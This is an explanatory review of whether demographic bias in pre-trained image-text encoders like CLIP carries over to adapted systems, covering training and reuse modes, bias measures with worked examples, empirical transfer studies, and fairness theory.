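# Whether demographic bias in pre-trained image-text encoders carries over to downstream tasks

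## What image-text encoders are, how they are reused, and what it means for bias to carry over

An image-text encoder is a model that turns images and text into vectors (lists of numbers) that a computer can compare. The best-known example is CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021. OpenAI trained CLIP to match images with their captions, but developers mostly use it as a component of other systems, such as image classifiers, search systems, captioning programs, and chat assistants that answer questions about photographs.

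CLIP and its successors learned social stereotypes from web data, and they work better for some groups of people than for others. Whether these faults survive further training determines where to try to fix them. If they survive, correcting one widely shared encoder would improve every system that uses it. If training on the new task's data removes them, that data should be the focus, and an audit of the encoder predicts little about the finished system.

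### Contrastive pre-training

Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) describe how they built CLIP in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*. They collected 400 million image-text pairs from the internet and trained two networks on them from scratch. The image encoder turns a picture into a vector, and the text encoder does the same for a caption. A final linear step maps both outputs into one shared space, so a photograph of a dog and the words "a photo of a dog" can be close together.

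Training proceeds in batches of N pairs, with N = 32,768 for CLIP. The two encoders produce N image vectors and N text vectors, and comparing every image with every text gives an N × N table of cosine similarities, which measure how closely two vectors point in the same direction. The N entries on the diagonal belong to real pairs. The other N² − N are mismatches. Training pushes the diagonal up and everything else down. If s(i, j) is the similarity of image i and text j, multiplied by a learned scale, then the penalty for image i is

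−log [ exp s(i, i) / Σⱼ exp s(i, j) ],

which is small only when the image's own caption beats all the others in the batch. Each caption incurs the matching penalty over the images, and the average of the two drives the updates to both encoders.

The encoders learn what dogs and doctors look like only by matching pictures to captions. Any visible feature that helps pick the right caption out of 32,768 candidates lowers the penalty. This includes the apparent gender of the person in the picture, if captions with a certain word tend to accompany pictures of men.

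### Four ways to reuse an encoder

The ways of reusing an encoder differ in which weights further training can change, and so in what it can overwrite.

| Mode of reuse | What training changes | The image encoder's weights |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot use | Nothing | Stay as they were |
| Linear probe | One linear classifier on top | Stay as they were |
| Full fine-tuning | The encoder and any new task layers | Can all change |
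| Frozen encoder with a connector | The connector, and often the language model | Stay as they were |

Zero-shot use means applying the encoder to a task with no further training. To sort pictures into classes, a developer writes a short text for each class, such as "a photo of a cat", and the system picks the text whose vector is closest to the image's. CLIP reached 76.2% accuracy this way on ImageNet, a standard test with 1,000 classes, without using any of its 1.28 million labelled training images. Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos (2026) point out in *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* that zero-shot use has no task-specific stage that could correct a bias, so any bias the encoder learned reaches users.

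A linear probe is a linear classifier that a developer trains on the outputs of a frozen encoder. The encoder's outputs stay fixed, but the way the classifier weighs them can change the results considerably. Radford and colleagues tested CLIP both zero-shot and with a linear probe on FairFace, a set of face photographs labelled for perceived race, gender and age. In zero-shot use, CLIP identified the labelled race correctly for 58.3% of the faces in the category White and 91.3% of the others. With a linear probe, the figures were 93.4% and 92.8%, so the gap shrank from 33 points to less than one. Some of the zero-shot error may have come from the text side, since a probe replaces the class names with weights fitted to labelled examples.

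Full fine-tuning updates every weight in the encoder, so it can overwrite what the encoder learned in pre-training. Radford and colleagues preferred linear probes for judging CLIP because fine-tuning can "compensate for and potentially mask failures" of pre-training. Masking is a concern because a repair may hold only for data like the task's own. Their results hint at this even for linear classifiers. Fitting one to ImageNet raised accuracy there by 9.2 points, while average accuracy on seven sets of images from other sources fell slightly.

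The remaining mode joins a frozen encoder to a language model through a connector, a small trained network that converts image vectors into a form the language model can process. *Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023) introduced a simple version in an assistant named LLaVA, where a single trainable matrix converts CLIP's features into vectors of the same size as the language model's word vectors. The survey *Multimodal Foundation Models* (2023) describes two training stages, the first updating only the matrix and the second updating the matrix and the language model together, with CLIP unchanged in both.

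Current systems do not all follow that pattern. *Grounded 3D-Aware Spatial Vision-Language Modeling* (2026) describes a model whose developers kept its encoder, SigLIP, frozen. According to the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025), the Qwen team trained only the connector of its widely used open assistant on about 67 billion tokens, then trained the encoder, connector and language model together on roughly two trillion. Others then adapt the finished assistant with the encoder frozen again, as *Read Before You Use* (2026) did by tuning only the language part of Qwen3-VL. "Frozen" therefore describes a stage of training, and a single product's encoder may be frozen in some stages and trained in others.

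Some recent models have no separate encoder, so the question of transfer from one does not arise. Google's Gemma 4 12B, for instance, feeds patches of pixels straight to the language model. In models that do have an encoder, the language model can depend heavily on what the encoder learned in pre-training. In *What Does the Visual Encoder Buy?*, Ge, Li and Qiu (2026) trained a small language model on images with and without a frozen SigLIP 2 encoder. For digits in answers about documents, access to the image raised accuracy from 62% to 90% with the encoder, but by only 2 to 3 points without it. Over a run of 8 billion tokens, an encoder of the same design that started from random weights extracted no more layout information from documents than a model without an encoder. The study did not measure demographic bias.

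### Bias in the encoder, and where it comes from

Radford and colleagues at OpenAI found bias in CLIP before releasing it. They had the model classify 10,000 FairFace images zero-shot, adding four non-human classes, such as "gorilla", and three crime-related classes, such as "thief", to the ordinary demographic ones. CLIP put about 14% of the images of Black people in a non-human class, against less than 8% for every other group. It put 16.5% of the images of men and 9.8% of the images of women in a crime-related class. These rates depend on the choice of classes as well as on the encoder. When the researchers added a "child" class, the share of images of three-to-nine-year-olds that CLIP put in the crime-related and non-human classes fell from 35.0% to 4.3%.

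The training data is the most obvious possible source of bias, but testing this took a long time because nobody had demographic labels for web-scale image collections. Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025), in *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, supplied them for a public collection of 400 million image-text pairs used to train several open versions of CLIP. They detected people automatically, kept the roughly 200 million detections large enough to judge, and labelled each for perceived gender and race or ethnicity with classifiers trained for the purpose. Men made up about 42% of the detections and women 35%, with the rest mixed or unclear. Among images whose captions contained a crime-related word, men appeared 57% more often than their overall share would predict, Black people 51% more often, and people of Middle Eastern appearance 206% more often.

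They then asked how well such counts predict the bias of a trained model. For each of 2,261 social categories ("sailor", "client", "homeowner"), they took the captions containing the word, kept those whose images showed only women or only men, and computed the proportion showing women. They compared this with whether CLIP's vector for the word lay closer to images of women or of men. A linear fit between the two measures accounted for 57% to 71% of the variance in CLIP's gender bias, depending on the source of the test images. The same analysis of pictures from Stable Diffusion, an image generator trained on related data, gave 63% to 64%. They summarize these results by saying that a linear fit predicts 60 to 70% of gender bias in the two models.

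That percentage concerns how categories differ from one another in their lean towards men or women, so it does not mean that clean data would remove 60 to 70% of the bias. The study is correlational, and its results for race and ethnicity were inconclusive because too few of the words occurred with images of non-white people. Alabdulmohsin, Wang and colleagues (2024) provide better evidence of cause in *CLIP the Bias*. They trained more than 150 CLIP models on original and rebalanced data, and found that balancing the data for perceived gender and occupation reduced the models' gender bias, though not to zero. The link from web data to encoder is therefore fairly secure, at least for gender, but the link from encoder to finished system is disputed.

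### Three kinds of bias

"Bias" covers at least three different faults in this literature, and an encoder can have one without the others.

Association bias is a model's tendency to link a group with a concept more than the image warrants. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues give the example of CLIP linking cars, ties and tools with men.

A performance gap is a difference in accuracy, or another quality score, between demographic groups. The standard example uses CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits in which most people with blond hair are women. Sarridis and colleagues tested 194 image-text encoders on zero-shot classification of the portraits as blond or not blond, and accuracy was typically lowest for blond men. The example also shows how one kind of bias can contribute to another, since an association between blondness and women would lead an encoder to misclassify blond men.

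A model has representation bias if it favours one demographic group on average across images that give no evidence of any group. To test for it, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues took 8,000 random ImageNet pictures and compared the probabilities that CLIP assigned to "man" and "woman". Without this bias, the two probabilities should be equal on average.

Distinguishing the three kinds of bias prevents some bad inferences. CLIP classified gender zero-shot with over 95% accuracy for every racial category in FairFace, yet it put men into crime-related classes far more often than women. A team that checked only for performance gaps in gender classification would have missed this disparity. The three kinds may also respond differently to further training, so evidence that one fades does not show that the others do.

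### Why a biased system does not prove transfer

Suppose a captioning program built on CLIP describes men in white coats as doctors and women in white coats as nurses. The program has downstream bias, meaning bias in the adapted system's outputs on its task. CLIP very likely has a similar pre-training bias, meaning bias measurable in the encoder before any adaptation. But the pre-training bias may not have caused the downstream bias. The language model that writes the captions was also trained on web data, and the people who wrote the example captions for the task may have shared the stereotype. Either could lead to the same captions even if the encoder were unbiased.

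*From Global to Local* (Ramos, Hirota and colleagues, 2025) defines bias transfer causally, as biases of a pre-trained model inducing biases in its downstream counterpart. The direct way to test for it is to change the encoder's bias, keep the task data and the rest of the training fixed, and see whether the outputs change. Much of the available evidence does not come from such tests, because retraining encoders is expensive. A correlation between encoder bias and task bias is easier to obtain, but it is weaker evidence because the same culture shapes both the pre-training data and the task data, so the two biases could be correlated without one causing the other.

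### The question began with language models

Researchers first debated this question for text models. In *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning*, Jin, Barbieri and colleagues (2020) fine-tuned RoBERTa, a pre-trained language model, on one task with an added objective that discouraged bias. They then discarded the classifier, kept the encoder, and fine-tuned it again on new data without that objective. Part of the reduction in bias remained. One test measured how unevenly hate-speech classifiers raised false alarms across sentences that mention different groups (lower is better). When both rounds of training drew on the same collection of posts, the score was 10.0 with the mitigated encoder and 17.7 with an encoder that had gone through the same two rounds without mitigation.

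The benefit was smaller across different datasets. For one pair, the bias score was 20.0 when RoBERTa was fine-tuned directly, 14.0 after an extra round of training without mitigation, and 12.2 when that round included mitigation, so most of the improvement came from the extra training rather than the mitigation. On a task that required identifying whom a pronoun refers to, the mitigated encoder ended up more biased than one that was only fine-tuned. Freezing the encoder reduced bias for one pair of datasets but increased it for two others.

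Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022), in *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*, named the bias transfer hypothesis, the idea that stereotypes and other biased associations in a pre-trained model carry over into harmful behaviour on specific tasks after fine-tuning. They tested it on RoBERTa with two tasks, predicting occupations from online biographies and flagging toxic Wikipedia comments. Before fine-tuning, they added noise to the model's word vectors, subtracted the directions that carry bias, or replaced the pre-trained weights with random ones.

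In occupation classification, upstream changes had almost no effect on downstream bias. After mitigation, the classifier still recognised surgeons 1.3 times more often from biographies with "he" than from biographies with "she". A model with no pre-training showed nearly the same pattern of bias across occupations, with a correlation of 0.93. Pre-training bias and downstream bias were initially correlated, but the make-up of the task data explained most of that correlation. The classifier did worse for women in occupations with few "she" biographies.

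On the toxicity task, however, noise or random weights modestly reduced the median bias. The largest biases remained. Steed and colleagues also deleted all comments with identity terms such as "gay" from the task data. A model without pre-training then lost its old pattern of bias, while the pre-trained model kept it almost intact (a correlation of 0.93 with the original). The pre-trained model had apparently learned from the web how people use those words, and nothing left in the task data contradicted that.

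The two studies conflict less than their titles suggest. Jin and colleagues retrained the whole encoder on a related task, whereas Steed and colleagues mostly edited its word vectors, a shallower change that later training could more easily undo. Steed and colleagues interpret Jin and colleagues' earlier result as support for the view that fine-tuning can partly overwrite what a model learned in pre-training.

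Each of the two studies suggests an intuition that also applies to images. One is that biased features persist, because training on a new task starts from them and tends to leave features that already work unchanged. The other is that task data overwrite biased features, because the system's behavior ultimately depends on the labels it trained on. If biased features persist, replacing a more biased encoder with a less biased one should change how biased the finished system is. If task data overwrite them, systems trained on the same task data should end up about equally biased whichever encoder they started from.

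## How bias is measured before and after adaptation

Testing either prediction requires measuring bias in both the encoder and the adapted system. The two measurements rarely use the same formula, because an encoder outputs vectors and similarities, while an adapted system outputs labels, answers or captions. The table lists the measures that recur in studies of bias transfer.

| Measure | Applied to | What it captures | How to read it |
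|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding association test | Encoder | Association bias | 0 = no association |
| MaxSkew@k | Encoder | Association bias in search results | 0 = groups appear in the target shares |
| KL-divergence of recall | Encoder | Performance gap | 0 = equal recall |
| Differences in false positive rate, demographic parity and equalized odds | Task outputs | Gaps in error rates or prediction rates | 0 = no gap |
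| Equity-scaled AUC | Task outputs | Overall performance, marked down for gaps | Equals the plain AUC if there is no gap |
| Directional bias amplification | Task outputs | Bias amplification | Above 0 = more biased than the data |
| LIC | Captions | Bias amplification | Above 0 = more biased than human captions |
| Bias transfer score | Encoder, before and after fine-tuning | Whether similarities keep their order | 1 = same order |

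### Association tests on the encoder's vectors

The embedding association test adapts a test from psychology in which people sort words or pictures at speed, and faster sorting indicates a stronger mental association. Steed and Caliskan (2020), in *Image Representations Learned With Unsupervised Pre-Training Contain Human-like Biases*, extended a version for word vectors to images. The test needs two sets of pictures for concepts, such as offices (X) and kitchens (Y), and two for groups, such as men (A) and women (B). For each concept picture w, the researcher computes

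s(w, A, B) = mean cos(w, a) over A − mean cos(w, b) over B,

which is positive if the encoder places w closer to the men. The effect size is

d = [mean of s over X − mean of s over Y] / standard deviation of s over X and Y together.

Suppose two office pictures have s-values of 0.05 and 0.03, and two kitchen pictures have 0.00 and −0.02. The means differ by 0.05 and the standard deviation of all four values is 0.027, so d is about 1.9. When the two sets are the same size, d cannot exceed 2.

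A permutation test estimates whether such a result could be due to chance. The researcher sums s over X, subtracts the sum over Y (here 0.10), and repeats this for every way of dividing the same pictures into two equal sets. The p-value is the share of all divisions, including the original, that produce a difference at least as large as the original one. Four pictures allow only six divisions, so p cannot fall below 1/6, or 0.17, however biased the encoder is. Eight pictures allow 70, which lowers the minimum to 0.014. Steed and Caliskan therefore warn that a non-significant result does not show an absence of bias. The two image-only encoders they tested matched documented human biases in eight of 15 tests, and the other seven tests used only small sets of pictures.

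Significant results can also be misleading. *Privacy-preserving Object Detection* (2021) reports the same test on several object-detection networks, including one with random weights. Even this untrained network had significant associations in some categories, which suggests that the tests combining race and gender were producing false positives. An untrained network is easy to add as a control, and it helps researchers avoid mistaking quirks of the chosen pictures for learned stereotypes.

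Because the formula divides by the standard deviation, the effect size can stay the same after fine-tuning even if the associations have weakened. If fine-tuning shrank every s-value in the example to a tenth of its size, d would still be 1.9.

A variant scores one picture or text at a time. Ghate, Charlesworth and colleagues (2025), in *Biases Propagate in Encoder-based Vision-Language Models*, take the vector w of a single face photograph and compare it with 25 positive words (A) and 25 negative words (B), each placed in a neutral sentence such as "This is the word happy." The score is

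[mean cos(w, a) − mean cos(w, b)] / standard deviation of cos(w, x) over all the words.

Having a score for every photograph lets them check whether the faces that lie closer to negative words also retrieve more negative text.

### Search results and recall

MaxSkew@k comes from research on ranking job candidates on LinkedIn. Given a description that mentions no group, such as "a smart person", the encoder ranks a pool of face photographs by similarity. For each group, the researcher divides its share of the top k images (f) by its share of the whole pool (f′), and keeps the largest logarithm:

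MaxSkew@k = max over groups of ln(f / f′).

If half the images in the pool show men and 70 of the top 100 results show men, the score is ln(0.7/0.5), or about 0.34. The score would be the same if 70 of the results showed women, so it does not show which group the encoder favoured.

Papers also differ in how they define skew. *Evaluating the Fairness of Discriminative Foundation Models in Computer Vision* (Ali, Kleindessner and colleagues, 2023) takes the absolute value of each logarithm, so the same search scores 0.51 because women are underrepresented (ln(0.3/0.5) = −0.51). It also uses equal shares as the target, whereas Ramos and colleagues use the shares in the pool. If women make up 30% of both the pool and the results, the skew is 0.51 when the target is equal shares and zero when it is the pool's shares.

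Researchers usually average bias scores over many descriptions, but positive and negative scores can cancel out. Ali and colleagues criticise an earlier study of CLIP for averaging signed scores. If "home-maker" returns mostly women and "technician" mostly men, the average looks neutral. Signed averages suit representation bias, but they can miss association bias entirely. MaxSkew is never negative, so its scores don't cancel out, but a high average doesn't show which group each description favoured.

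KL-divergence of recall measures a performance gap. Recall@k is the share of images for which the encoder ranks the correct caption among its top k. Ramos and colleagues compute it for each group, divide each group's recall by the sum of the recalls to get shares p, and measure how far those are from equal shares q:

KL = Σ p ln(p / q).

Recalls of 60% and 50% become shares of 0.545 and 0.455, whose divergence from equal shares is about 0.004. Recalls of 60% and 40% give 0.020, so doubling the gap from 10 to 20 percentage points multiplies the score by almost five. Recalls of 6% and 5% also give 0.004, because the score depends only on the ratio of the two recalls.

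Ramos and colleagues apply the same formula after adaptation, to accuracy in answering questions about images and to a score for how closely captions resemble human ones. This makes the two stages easier to compare, but the formula doesn't show which group the gap favors. An encoder that works better for men and an adapted system that works better for women can have identical bias scores, so the bias would seem to have carried over when it had reversed.

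### Error rates and prediction rates

Researchers can measure bias in an adapted classifier by counting its decisions. In *Directional Bias Amplification*, Wang and Russakovsky (2021) give an example in which the usual measures based on such counts give conflicting results. A set of images contains 40 women, 30 of them painting, and 40 men, 10 of them painting. Suppose a classifier for painting labels every man correctly but labels 35 women as painting, the 30 who are and five who are not.

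The false positive rate, the share of people not painting whom the classifier labels as painting, is 50% for women and 0% for men, a difference of 50 points. The true positive rate, the share of painters it recognises, is 100% for both. The equalized odds difference is usually the larger of these two gaps, here 50 points. The demographic parity difference compares how often each group receives the label, regardless of whether the label is correct. Women receive it 87.5% of the time and men 25%, a difference of 62.5 points.

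A perfect classifier would still have a demographic parity difference of 50 points here, because more of the women really are painting. Ali and colleagues therefore choose the measure by the task. They use demographic parity for subjective choices such as "criminal" against "innocent person", where a photograph cannot justify either answer, and gaps in true positive rates for tasks with agreed labels, such as whether someone wears glasses. For both measures, they report the largest gap between any two groups.

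Now suppose the classifier misses five of the 30 women painting and makes no other error. The false positive difference is zero, although the classifier still performs worse for women. Accuracy is 87.5% for women and 100% for men in both cases, so the accuracy gap doesn't show whether the classifier exaggerates or understates the link between women and painting.

These gaps also vary from one training run to the next. Wang and Russakovsky trained three network designs five times each on CelebA portraits. The designs ranked consistently on precision, but their ranges overlapped on false positive differences and bias amplification, so the results didn't establish which design was fairer. In their survey of recent papers, 25 of 48 reported a fairness measure without error bars. Researchers who fine-tune each encoder only once can therefore mistake random variation for bias transfer, or miss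 transfer because of it.

Medical studies often use a measure that combines accuracy and fairness. The AUC, or area under the curve, is the probability that a model gives a random patient with a disease a higher score than a random patient without it. Equity-scaled AUC divides the overall value by one plus the sum of the groups' deviations from it:

ES-AUC = AUC / (1 + Σ |AUC − AUC of group a|).

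Bakker, Bernardy and colleagues (2025), in *On the Reproducibility of "FairCLIP"*, provide a worked case, a linear probe on CLIP that detects the eye disease glaucoma. The overall AUC was 76.48%, with 80.11% for Asian patients, 73.38% for Black patients and 76.85% for white patients. The deviations add up to 7.10 points, so the scaled value is 76.48/1.071, or about 71.4%. (Their printed formula has a minus sign, but their own results fit only the plus sign, which *Fair-MoE* (2025) also gives.)

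The largest deviation in this example comes from Asian patients, the group for which the model works best. If the AUC for this group fell to the overall average and nothing else changed, the scaled score would rise to about 73.9%, although no patient would be better off. Group-level scores reveal this levelling down, and *FairEnc* (2026) reports them, along with the score of the worst-off group, next to the overall and equity-scaled figures. Scaled scores for race and for gender are also not directly comparable, because the sum of deviations grows with the number of groups.

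### Bias amplification and its direction

Bias amplification, unlike the measures described so far, accounts for bias in the training data by comparing a model's predictions with the correlations in that data. The survey *Fairness and Bias Mitigation in Computer Vision* (2024) explains that a model that predicts a label at different rates for men and women amplifies bias only if those rates differ from the ones in the training set.

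Wang and Russakovsky separate two directions. In the attribute-to-task direction, a person's gender influences the predicted activity or object. In the task-to-attribute direction, the activity or object influences the predicted gender. For groups a and labels t, their measure is

BiasAmp = average over all pairs (a, t) of +Δ if a and t are positively correlated in the data, and −Δ otherwise.

In the attribute-to-task direction, Δ is the rate at which the model predicts label t for group a minus the true rate of t in that group. In the task-to-attribute direction, Δ is the rate at which the model predicts a among images with label t minus the true rate of a among those images.

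In the painting example, the classifier labels 87.5% of the women as painting when 75% are, so Δ is 0.125 for women and 0 for men, and the average is +0.0625. The classifier that misses five women scores −0.0625. The sign distinguishes these two cases, which the accuracy gap could not. For the other direction, suppose a system predicts the gender of the person in each of the 40 painting images, 30 of which show women, and it predicts "woman" for 34. The share of women rises from 75% to 85%, and the share of men falls from 25% to 15%. Both changes strengthen the existing correlation, so the score is +0.10.

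The distinction affects which part of a system needs repair. Under an earlier measure that mixed the directions, a model appeared to exaggerate the link between men and keyboards, because men made up 70% of the keyboard images in the data but 83% in the predictions. Wang and Russakovsky reanalysed the predictions and found that the model detected keyboards less often in pictures of men than it should have. The problem lay in the gender predictor, which predicted "man" for 78% of the images that actually contained keyboards. They also reduced the earlier measure's overall score from 0.040 to 0.001 just by moving the cut-off for predicting "man" so that the predicted share of men matched the real share.

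Here too, amplification for one pair can cancel out a reduction for another. Zero amplification does not guarantee fairness. Wang and Russakovsky give the example of a tool for predicting reoffending that scored close to zero at nearly every threshold but had large gaps in false positive rates between racial groups. Results also depend on the baseline. The pronouns that a language model filled in for various occupations showed amplification relative to an even gender split, but none relative to US labour statistics.

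*Evaluating Bias and Fairness in Gender-Neutral Pretrained Vision-and-Language Models* (Cabello, Bugliarello and colleagues, 2023) measures bias amplification, or how much more biased a model is than a baseline dataset, in pre-trained models and in the same models after fine-tuning. The test for pre-trained models hides the gender words in a caption and has the model fill them in. Using each stage's own training data as the baseline complicates comparisons between stages, because a fine-tuned model that copies a stereotype exactly from its task data scores zero, even if its outputs are more stereotyped than the pre-trained encoder's were.

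### Bias in the wording of captions

Captions are harder to score because they have no fixed set of labels. "A woman is cooking" and "a woman is making dinner" describe the same activity, but a simple count treats them as different. One solution is to measure how well a classifier can guess the demographic group from the output. *DPA* (2024) proposes such a measure for ordinary classification, in both directions. *Quantifying Societal Bias Amplification in Image Captioning* (Hirota, Nakashima and Garcia, 2022) introduced the standard version for captions, Leakage for Image Captioning (LIC).

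They begin by masking words that state the gender, such as "woman" or "he". They also replace any word in the human captions that the captioning model never uses, so that the richer human vocabulary does not distort the comparison. They then train one classifier to guess gender from the human captions and another to guess it from the model's captions. Each caption scores the classifier's confidence if the guess is right and zero if it is wrong. The average is LIC_D for the human captions and LIC_M for the model's, and

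LIC = LIC_M − LIC_D.

Suppose a classifier predicts gender correctly from three of four model captions, with confidences of 90%, 70% and 60%. LIC_M is then (90 + 70 + 60 + 0)/4 = 55. If the human captions score 35, LIC is 20, and the model's captions are more gendered than the human ones. Random guessing would give an LIC_M of 25, since the classifier would be right half the time with 50% confidence.

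LIC depends on the classifier used to compute it. For an older captioning model named NIC, a small text network trained from scratch gave an LIC of 3.7, indicating that NIC amplified gender bias. A fine-tuned version of BERT, a pre-trained language model, gave −0.8, indicating a slight reduction. Rankings were steadier, with the same models at the top and bottom for every text network that Hirota and colleagues tried. Ramos and colleagues also use BERT classifiers, so their LIC values are more reliable for ranking systems than for deciding whether a particular system amplifies bias.

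LIC can also contradict simpler measures. One captioning model was trained with an added objective meant to make it base its gender words on the person in the image. It got the gender wrong less often than the same model without that objective (7.7% against 12.9%), but its LIC was higher (11.8 against 7.2) because the rest of its wording had become more stereotyped.

### Comparing an encoder with its fine-tuned version

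A different approach applies one measure to the encoder's vectors before and after fine-tuning. Ranjit, Ray and colleagues (2023) collected sets of pictures showing an object alone, the object with a man, and the object with a woman for *Variation of Gender Biases in Visual Recognition Models Before and After Finetuning*. For each pair of sets they compared, they repeatedly drew a random picture from each set and averaged the cosine similarity of the two pictures' vectors. The bias transfer score is the Spearman rank correlation between the averages before fine-tuning and those after. It is 1 if fine-tuning leaves the order of the pairs unchanged, and near 0 if the new order is unrelated to the old one. A second version uses the similarity of pictures within each set.

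The name promises more than the formula delivers, as two invented outcomes show.

| Pair of image sets | Before | After, outcome A | After, outcome B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cars with men, cars alone | 0.80 | 0.62 | 0.80 |
| Cars with women, cars alone | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Refrigerators with men, refrigerators alone | 0.50 | 0.59 | 0.75 |
| Refrigerators with women, refrigerators alone | 0.70 | 0.61 | 0.95 |
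| Bias transfer score | | 1.0 | 0.6 |

In outcome A, fine-tuning cuts the gender difference for both objects from 0.20 to 0.02, but the similarities stay in the same order, so the score is a perfect 1. In outcome B, both gender differences stay at 0.20, but the score falls because all refrigerator pictures have become more alike. A high score therefore shows that the encoder's similarities kept their order, but not that bias survived. The numbers are also noisy because one of the two collections has only 206 pictures, in 13 sets.

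### Where the demographic labels come from

Every measure that compares groups requires group labels, which usually record someone else's impression of the person. Ali and colleagues note that outsiders sorted the faces in FairFace into two genders and seven racial groups, which may not match how the people identify. Ghate and colleagues instead use the Chicago Face Database, whose participants stated their own race and gender. It has only 597 photographs, compared with more than 100,000 in FairFace, and its posed portraits differ from the pictures most systems process.

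Other researchers infer gender from captions. Cabello and colleagues label an image male if most of its captions contain a word such as "boy" and none contains a female word, and do the reverse for female. They label images with mostly neutral words "neutral" and discard those whose captions mention both genders. These labels match only 66.3% of the labels that people assigned by looking at the pictures in COCO, a widely used collection of captioned photographs. Some of the disagreement may come from the neutral category, since a caption can say "person" where a viewer sees a woman.

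Labelling errors tend to hide bias. If random mistakes swapped the labels of 15% of the people in two groups of equal size, a true accuracy gap of 10 points would be measured as 7. Mistakes that follow stereotypes could distort the result in either direction. Comparisons between stages are also less reliable when the labels change from one stage to the next. For instance, Ramos and colleagues compare some encoders' bias by ethnicity with downstream bias by skin tone, though they acknowledge that the two are not interchangeable.

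### One encoder, different images

An encoder's level of bias varies with the images used to test it, even when the measure and labels are fixed. Ramos and colleagues tested this with 29 CLIP models that differed in size and training, using 4,614 demographically labelled photographs of people. They grouped the photographs by similarity separately in each model's vector space, then looked for sets of at least 100 images that all the models had grouped together. They found five such sets, each with a recognisable theme. For each set, they ranked the models by bias and compared the ranking with the one for the whole collection.

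| Image cluster | Rank correlation with the whole set, gender | Rank correlation with the whole set, skin tone |
|---|---|---|
| Watermarked photos | 0.59 | 0.56 |
| Sports | −0.01 | −0.08 |
| Music | 0.29 | 0.15 |
| Walking | 0.16 | 0.23 |
| Guitars | −0.12 | Undefined |

Only the correlations for watermarked photos were statistically significant. The model with the fourth-lowest gender bias on the whole collection had the highest bias on pictures with guitars.

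Some of this inconsistency is probably noise. In a cluster of 50 men and 50 women, a recall gap of 10 points can easily arise by chance, and with only 29 models a moderate correlation can fail to reach significance. But any audit that used a similar number of images would be similarly noisy, so a developer who picks the encoder that is least biased on a general collection may still not get the least biased one for the pictures the product will process.

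The finding also affects how to interpret studies that correlate pre-training bias with downstream bias, including the one Ramos and colleagues then ran. They measured some encoder biases on FairFace portraits and the downstream biases on everyday scenes from COCO. A weak correlation between such measurements could mean that the bias did not transfer, or only that an encoder's bias on portraits poorly predicts its bias on everyday scenes.

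## What theory predicts about a classifier trained on biased features

Mathematics settles part of the question before anyone measures a real system. Suppose an encoder's features, the numbers it outputs for an image, carry no information about a person's gender. Then no classifier that works from those features alone can give a label to men more often than to women. To prove it, write Z for the features, A for the protected attribute, and h(z) for the probability that the classifier gives the label to an image with features z. Group a receives the label at the rate

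P(label | A = a) = Σ h(z) P(Z = z | A = a), summed over all feature values z.

If Z is statistically independent of A, every feature value is equally common in both groups, so the sum is the same for both.

The proof works for any h, so the guarantee covers every task, including ones nobody had in mind when building the encoder. But the guarantee holds only if group information reaches the prediction through the features alone. An assistant that also processes the question "What is she doing?" doesn't meet this condition, because it gets the person's gender from the text.

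### How much disparity the features allow

Real features nearly always carry some group information. McNamara, Ong and Williamson (2017), in *Provably Fair Representations*, worked out how much disparity a given amount allows. In one of their examples, a credit bureau prepares data for a bank and needs a limit on the disparity that any use of the data could cause. They treat the bank's decisions as if they were guesses at gender. The balanced error rate (BER) of such guesses is the average of the error rates for women and for men. Let Ŷ be the prediction, A = 1 for women and A = 0 for men, and suppose women receive the label more often. The demographic parity difference is then

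P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1) − P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0) = 1 − P(Ŷ = 0 | A = 1) − P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0) = 1 − 2 BER.

No classifier on these features can guess gender better than the best gender classifier, so the difference can't exceed 1 − 2 BER*, where BER* is the lowest balanced error rate that any gender classifier achieves on these features.

If the best gender classifier is wrong 45% of the time, no task can produce a gender difference above 10 percentage points, but the limit rises to 90 points if the classifier is wrong only 5% of the time. CLIP was at least that accurate on FairFace, so the limit rules out almost nothing for it. McNamara and colleagues also warn against relying on a weak gender classifier, because its errors would make the features look safer than they are.

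Ramos and colleagues cite this literature as the rationale for research on bias transfer, but the theorem supports only half of the expectation. It guarantees equal prediction rates when features contain no group information, but rates can also be equal when features do contain it. For example, a classifier that gives everyone the same label has a parity difference of zero on any encoder, and a useful classifier can come close to zero if it relies on features unrelated to gender. The 90-point limit is for the worst case, where the task is to predict gender itself.

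Methods for removing a demographic attribute from an encoder's features usually don't guarantee that all information about it is gone. Fair PCA, which Ali and colleagues applied to CLIP, is meant to produce features from which no function can recover the attribute. Such features may not exist, so the method only makes every linear function of the features uncorrelated with the attribute. A linear classifier then gives each group the same average score, but the share of each group scoring above a cut-off can still differ. Suppose half the men score 1 and half score −1, while a quarter of the women score 3 and the rest score −1. Both groups average 0, but a cut-off at 0 gives the label to 50% of the men and 25% of the women.

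### Equal rates do not mean equal accuracy

Even the full guarantee concerns only how often each group receives a label. Shen, Wong and Kankanhalli (2021), in *Fair Representation*, point out that perfectly fair features can still produce maximally unfair error rates. For example, if half the men and half the women truly have the label, a single feature could equal the true label for men and its opposite for women. That feature is independent of gender, and a classifier that copies it gives the label to half of each group, but it is right about every man and wrong about every woman.

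Shen and colleagues rule out such cases by also requiring the features to predict the task label well. They define α as the distance between the two groups' feature distributions, which equals the same 1 − 2 BER* as before, and β as a measure of how poorly the features separate positive from negative examples. Both range from 0 to 1. They then prove that seven fairness measures, including gaps in true and false positive rates, are at most a constant times the larger of α and β. There is no such guarantee for tasks that the features predict badly, though they argue that nobody is likely to deploy such an inaccurate classifier.

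A classifier cannot score perfectly on both if the groups differ in their base rates, the shares that truly have the label. Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, calculated how much accuracy is lost. In the earlier example, 75% of the women and 25% of the men are painting. A classifier with equal prediction rates labels the same share q of each group as painting, so its error rate is at least |0.75 − q| for women and at least |q − 0.25| for men. These add up to at least 0.5 whatever q is, so at least one group has an error rate of 25% or more. Better engineering cannot lower this limit on the total, and Zhao and Gordon (2022), in a journal version with the same title, showed how to construct a randomised classifier that reaches it.

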